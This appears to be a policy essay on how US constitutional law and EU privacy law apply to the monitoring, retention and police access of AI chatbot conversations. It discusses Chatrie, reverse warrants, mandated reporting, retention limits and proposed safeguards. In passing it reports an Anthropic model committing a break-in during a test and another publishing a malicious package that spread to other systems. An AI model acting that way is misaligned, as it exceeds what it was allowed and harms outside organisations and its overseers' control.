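The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government, which usually means that police need a warrant. In the 1970s the Supreme Court made a large exception, the third-party doctrine, under which people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to a business, such as cheques they pass to a bank or numbers they dial. If courts applied this doctrine strictly to chatbots, police could read anyone's conversations without a warrant under the Constitution.

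Two later rulings narrowed the doctrine. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that police need a warrant to make a provider hand over the contents of emails. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for a week of records showing where a phone had been. De Mello Barreto lists three factors that lower courts have taken from *Carpenter*: how revealing the data are, how much they cover, and whether their collection is "inescapable and automatic".

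In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court narrowed the doctrine again. Police investigating a bank robbery in Virginia had a warrant for Google's location records of every phone within 150 metres of the robbery. Google first gave them anonymous data on 19 users. The police cut the list to nine and then to three, and obtained the names of those three, who included Okello Chatrie. The Court held, six to three, that obtaining these records was a search.

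| Factor from *Carpenter* | How it applies to chatbot conversations | What *Chatrie* adds |
|---|---|---|
| How revealing the data are | Strongly, because people write down their thoughts, which police could only guess at from a phone's movements | The Court compared location records to emails and documents that a user regards as his own |
| How much they cover | Fairly strongly, since one account may hold years of conversations | Two hours of data were enough, so a short extract may have protection too |
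| Whether collection is inescapable | Weakly, because users choose what to type | The Court rejected the argument that Chatrie had lost his privacy by switching the location service on |

The last row probably matters most for AI. Before the ruling, De Mello Barreto considered this the weakest part of the case for protecting chatbot conversations. The Court has since reasoned that nearly everything people do on a phone requires some deliberate act, and that they don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do."

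The ruling still does not settle the question, because it never mentions AI, and the ACLU of Massachusetts, a civil liberties group, accepts that the comparison with emails is a nonbinding remark. Federal courts did not appear to have decided, as of May, whether users have a reasonable expectation of privacy in chatbot histories, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026). Suarez and Mieczkowski argue in *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) that lawyers should rely mainly on *Warshak*, because a prompt resembles an email much more than a location.

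The Supreme Court would probably require a warrant for chatbot conversations, since they are at least as personal as the records it has just protected. But a court could find some support for ruling the other way. The privacy blog TeachPrivacy points out that banks and telephones were also indispensable in the 1970s, so the Court's reason for treating smartphones differently is not fully convincing. Fallon, a lawyer, cites a pre-*Chatrie* Pennsylvania Supreme Court ruling that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches.

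Even when police would normally need a warrant, they can act without one in an emergency. Courts may also admit evidence from an unlawful search if officers reasonably relied on a warrant. In Chatrie's case, the trial judge found that the warrant plainly violated the Constitution but still admitted the evidence.

While the law remains uncertain, companies' policies also matter. OpenAI discloses the content of conversations only for a warrant or its equivalent, whereas xAI's policy also mentions subpoenas and court orders. A subpoena usually requires much less evidence of a crime than a warrant, so the same conversation may be less protected on one chatbot than on another.

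### Finding a user from a prompt

Police normally ask for the records of a known suspect. In a reverse warrant, they give a company some fact about the crime and ask which users match it. In 2025, American investigators used one to try to identify a suspect in a child exploitation case whom they knew only by an online name. He had told an undercover investigator that he had asked ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. The warrant required OpenAI to identify the user who had typed that prompt on about 18 April.

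That prompt was so unusual that probably only one person had entered it. A warrant for everyone who had asked about a common poison could identify thousands of students, novelists and worried parents. Use of such warrants can also grow quickly. Google received 982 geofence warrants, the kind used in *Chatrie*, in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. By 2021 they made up more than a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* (2026).

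The Supreme Court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant in *Chatrie* was specific enough. Another appeals court had ruled in 2024 that geofence warrants are general warrants, which allow the open-ended searches that the Fourth Amendment was written to prevent. Until the courts settle this, monitoring could make reverse searches easier, because a company that has scored every conversation for signs of violence has already built much of the index that police would want to search.

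### Why a duty to report is safer than a duty to search

The Fourth Amendment does not apply to a company that searches its own users' messages for its own reasons, but it does apply if the company is acting for the government. Lawmakers who want AI companies to report dangerous users therefore need to know when a legal duty makes a company a government agent.

The Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Carsten Rosenow* (2022) is the clearest ruling on whether a company's searches of its users' accounts count as government searches. Yahoo and Facebook had searched the accounts of a man who arranged to abuse children in the Philippines, and he argued that they did so on the government's behalf. Federal law requires such companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material, but it expressly does not require them to look for it. The court upheld his conviction, reasoning that "[m]andated reporting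 is different than mandated searching." Both companies were free not to search, and both had business reasons to do so, such as Yahoo's fear of losing advertisers.

The court contrasted this with *Skinner* (1989), a Supreme Court case about drug tests on railway workers. The regulations required some tests and only permitted others, but they barred workers from refusing and railways from bargaining away the right to test. The Supreme Court held that even the permitted tests counted as government searches. A law that made AI companies scan every conversation would resemble the railway rules much more than the duty to report abuse images.

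Such a law could still be constitutional, because the Supreme Court went on to uphold the railway tests as a reasonable safety measure. But in 2001 it rejected a state hospital's drug tests on pregnant women, which used the threat of arrest to push them into treatment. Courts might therefore uphold a duty to scan if a flag led only to a blocked answer, but strike it down if flags were reported to the police. They might also exclude the reported evidence, which could make it harder to convict the dangerous people the law was meant to catch.

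This makes it harder to set a minimum standard of review, which a reporting law would need to stop companies from avoiding reports by choosing not to check. In the United States, a rule about how staff handle conversations the company has already flagged would be legally safer than a rule about how much the company must scan.

The line is also easier to evade than it seems. Facebook automatically reviewed an account whenever it received a legal request marked "child safety". An FBI agent who subpoenaed Rosenow's basic account details unknowingly triggered a review, and the resulting report gave her information she would otherwise have needed a warrant to get. The Ninth Circuit accepted this because Facebook had chosen the policy itself. If an AI company adopted a similar policy, police who knew about it could have a suspect's conversations read by sending a routine request. The company could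 prevent this by not letting police requests trigger a review.

Police may look without a warrant at what a private party has already found, provided they learn nothing new. Inside Privacy reports that appeals courts disagree on how to apply this rule to reports of abuse images. If only software has scanned a conversation, a court could decide that an officer who opens it learns something new and so needs a warrant. Requiring a warrant would slow the police a little, but that would be a reasonable trade-off for keeping the company's reviewers out of the conversation, especially as the emergency exception would remain.

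### Why banks have to keep records

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required American banks to keep records of their customers and transactions. Opponents argued that a bank forced to keep these records was acting as a government agent and seizing its customers' papers. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), and repeated two years later that merely keeping the records "invade[s] no Fourth Amendment right of any depositor" (both opinions are on FindLaw).

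De Mello Barreto identifies three features that helped the law survive. The government could not see the records without legal process, the duty covered particular categories of transaction, and the records had a clear link to law enforcement. A law requiring AI companies to keep flagged conversations about building biological weapons could have all three. If the law instead required them to keep every conversation for a year, it would not be limited to particular categories, and after *Chatrie* a court would be less likely to treat the contents as ordinary business records.

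### When inspectors may enter a company

Companies have Fourth Amendment rights too, but in *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed police to inspect a car junkyard without a warrant because it belonged to a closely regulated industry. Such inspections must serve a substantial public interest and be necessary to make the regulation work. The law authorizing them must also limit when, where and what officials may inspect, so that it can substitute for a warrant.

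*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) kept this exception narrow. Los Angeles had required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer who asked. The Court struck the rule down because hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they complied. It named only four industries that it had treated as closely regulated: alcohol sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards.

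AI development is not one of these industries, and state laws that mostly require companies to publish safety frameworks and report incidents probably fall well short of making it one. An American regulator would therefore be wise to demand records by subpoena, which the company can challenge before complying. When surprise matters, for example because a company could tidy up before an audit, the regulator can ask a judge for an administrative warrant without telling the company. It needs neither a subpoena nor a warrant if the company agrees to the inspection, as Anthropic did with METR.

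The hotels in *Patel* won because of their own rights, not those of their guests. A company that consents to an inspection gives up its own objection, but after *Chatrie* it may not be able to waive its users' objections to officials reading their conversations. An agreement on inspections should therefore treat test results and users' conversations separately.

### The European test

Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, a law that restricts privacy must respect the essence of the right, pursue a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate. Necessity is close to D in the formula for net benefit, since a measure is unnecessary if a less intrusive one would work as well. But no benefit, however large, can justify a law that violates the essence of the right.

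European and American law differ most clearly on record-keeping. In 2014 the EU's highest court struck down a law that made telecoms companies keep data about everyone's calls and internet connections, though not the contents, for between six months and two years. The court objected that the law covered people with no link to serious crime. Later rulings allow such blanket storage for a limited time when a country faces a serious threat to its national security. A European law that made AI companies store every conversation would be at least as hard to defend, because it would cover contents too.

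The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also binds companies, including those that monitor for their own reasons.

| GDPR principle | What it would mean for a company that scans conversations |
|---|---|
| Purpose limitation | State the purpose of the scanning, and don't reuse the text for an incompatible one |
| Data minimisation | Show reviewers only as much of a conversation as they need |
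| Accuracy | Correct a mistaken flag |
| Storage limitation | Delete records once they are no longer needed for the stated purpose |
| Accountability | Be able to prove all of this to a regulator |

The GDPR also requires a company to have a legal basis for scanning. If the company relies on its own legitimate interests, it has to weigh them against its users' interests. Stricter rules apply to information about health, religion, politics and sex life, which people often discuss with chatbots. The GDPR does not forbid scanning or set a fixed deadline for deleting flagged conversations. Its principles suit AI monitoring better than the Fourth Amendment does, because companies do most of the monitoring. However, these principles leave a lot to the judgement of companies and regulators.

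### How long to keep conversations

Keeping records longer lets a company discover harm it missed at the time, but it also exposes more data to thieves, police and lawyers. In 2025, in a copyright lawsuit brought by *The New York Times*, a federal court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT's output logs, including conversations that users had deleted or marked as temporary. Suarez and Mieczkowski explain that the court later scaled back the duty to keep new data, but that the parties could still demand what OpenAI had already preserved.

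A court can suspend a company's promise to delete data by a set date. The order that made OpenAI keep users' chats had nothing to do with safety, and those users were not parties to the lawsuit. *The Surveillance State*, by the law firm Falcon Rappaport & Berkman, attacks the order for turning short-lived data into "permanent dossiers", which is an overstatement because the court scaled the order back.

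Stored conversations can also be used against the people who wrote them in their own lawsuits. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) summarises a Washington Post review that found chatbot conversations in 12 public court cases over two years. In one, a teenager was suing social media companies over his mental health. The companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history, including a message asking what his father meant by a remark about a million-dollar settlement. The teenager's lawyer said the messages did not affect the outcome.

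The risk of keeping records grows steadily with time, while the benefit probably levels off. Suppose a company stores a million conversations a day, and half of all serious misuse comes to light within 30 days, 80% within 90 days and 90% within a year.

| Retention | Conversations in storage | Share of serious misuse for which records still exist | Extra conversations stored per additional percentage point |
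|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 30 million | 50% | n/a |
| 90 days | 90 million | 80% | 2 million |
| 1 year | 365 million | 90% | 27.5 million |

With these figures, 90 days might be worthwhile, but a year would be much harder to justify. The percentages are assumptions, but companies could replace them with real ones by recording the age of each old conversation an investigation needs. Anthropic chose 30 days for its most capable models without publishing anything like this.

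Some evidence favours long storage. Anthropic discovered a break-in by one of its models about seven months after it happened, so a 30-day limit would have erased the transcript by then. But the transcript came from a test that involved no users. A company can keep its test records for years with little effect on anyone's privacy and still delete users' conversations after a month or so.

Retention limits are harder to set for flagged conversations, which Anthropic may keep for years, because most flags are false. It makes sense to keep a conversation longer once a reviewer has confirmed that it is dangerous. If the reviewer clears it, the normal deletion date should apply again, and the company should delete the classification score along with the text.

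Under the Stored Communications Act, American police can also send a company a preservation request, which requires it to keep one person's existing records for up to 180 days while investigators seek a court order. The police don't see the records in the meantime. The FBI sent Yahoo three such requests in the *Rosenow* investigation, and the Ninth Circuit found no unreasonable seizure. Preservation requests give investigators much of the benefit of long storage without applying it to everyone, but only if somebody becomes suspicious before the company deletes the records.

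A contract that promises no retention protects conversations best, because a company can't hand over what it doesn't have. In July 2025, for example, Google moved location records from its own servers to users' phones, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for them. But no-retention contracts also hide attacks spread over many requests, as Anthropic argued when it withdrew such contracts. The contracts are also for businesses, so people who confide in a chatbot about their health or marriage don't get this protection.

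### When the records serve another purpose

OpenAI's Project Lily shows why purpose limitation is hard to apply. IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, which summarises an investigation by the news site 404 Media, reports that OpenAI has hired hundreds of contractors to read excerpts from real ChatGPT conversations. The contractors summarise what the user wanted and rate several possible answers on a scale of one to seven. They do not see usernames, but each conversation comes with a summary of the user's past chats, which can include the user's location. Some users had asked ChatGPT to keep what they wrote confidential.

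OpenAI said that a filter first removes names, addresses, emails and phone numbers. It acknowledged that the filter can miss unusual identifying details, especially in short conversations. When 404 Media asked whether it had explicitly told users that contractors might read their prompts, OpenAI did not answer directly. After publication, it pointed to a page on its website where it says that humans may review content to "improve model performance".

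The setting that allows this is on by default for ordinary accounts, including paid ones, and off for business customers. Switching it off protects only later conversations. Anthropic told 404 Media that it uses human review to improve Claude only for users who have opted in.

OpenAI can reasonably argue that Project Lily does not abuse the data. It disclosed the purpose somewhere, and one of the project's aims is to reduce ChatGPT's tendency to flatter users, which several lawsuits link to suicides. Product improvement and safety overlap here, so a rule that allowed any use "for safety" would allow much of the project. A useful rule would have to name the permitted tasks and who may read the text for each.

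The project also matters for safety monitoring, because OpenAI's safety reviewers may read a conversation even if the user has opted out of training. Users can accept that exception if it stays narrow, but opting out would mean very little if the safety team could then pass the text to the people who improve the product. OpenAI's page would also be fairer if it told users plainly that contractors may read their chats, since few people would guess this from "improve model performance".

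### What stricter safeguards would miss

De Mello Barreto suggests six safeguards for a law requiring AI companies to monitor for catastrophic misuse, but accepts that some may prove unnecessary. Each would protect innocent users but also let some dangerous activity through.

Under the proposal, software would scan only for predefined signs of catastrophe, such as attempts to build biological weapons or hack critical infrastructure. It would have missed the Tumbler Ridge attacker's messages, and it would miss any method of attack that nobody had thought to list. These gaps would be a serious loss only if the list also limited what companies look for voluntarily, which it need not do. A narrow list makes compulsory scanning easier to defend in court, although the law would still be forcing companies to search.

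A ban on bulk transfers of unflagged conversations would help an attacker who asks one company's chatbot for half of a plan and another's for the rest, because each half might look harmless. Companies could reduce this problem by warning each other about suspicious accounts, since the Stored Communications Act lets them share account details, but not the contents of conversations, with anyone except a government. The record of the American phone programme suggests that the ban would do little harm.

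Compulsory deletion dates would favour patient attackers. If a group spread its questions about a pathogen over a year, the early questions could be deleted before the later ones raised suspicion. De Mello Barreto would let a warrant preserve particular records, but nobody can get a warrant before there is a suspect. It would be better to keep records longer for the few accounts that ask detailed questions about listed pathogens than to keep everyone's conversations for a year.

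The strictest proposal would bar the police from using the data for anything except preventing catastrophic harm. OpenAI says it found a man in Brazil who was planning to kill his son. If a scan for biological weapons turned up a plan like that, the police could not act on it. That seems unacceptable, so the law should make an exception for danger to life, but no others. American tax investigators already search bank reports routinely, and investigators would soon ask to search stored chatbot conversations for tax and drug crimes too.

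Independent boards would review the monitoring to prevent it from gradually expanding. If a company needed a board's approval before scanning for a new kind of attack, the approval could easily come too late. The malicious package that one of Anthropic's models published reached other organisations' systems within about an hour. The company should therefore be able to start scanning at once, but have to stop if the board does not approve within, say, two weeks.

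Finally, users could sue if someone improperly accessed or shared their data. This could make companies too cautious about reporting doubtful cases to the police. OpenAI makes about 800 police referrals a year at its recent rate. If 1% of them led to a $500,000 award, the cost would be $4 million a year, or $5,000 per referral. The law could protect reports made in good faith and still allow lawsuits over employees who browse conversations out of curiosity or pass them to another team. But users can't sue over access they never hear about, so the company would also have to tell them who had read their conversations, after a delay if the police were investigating.
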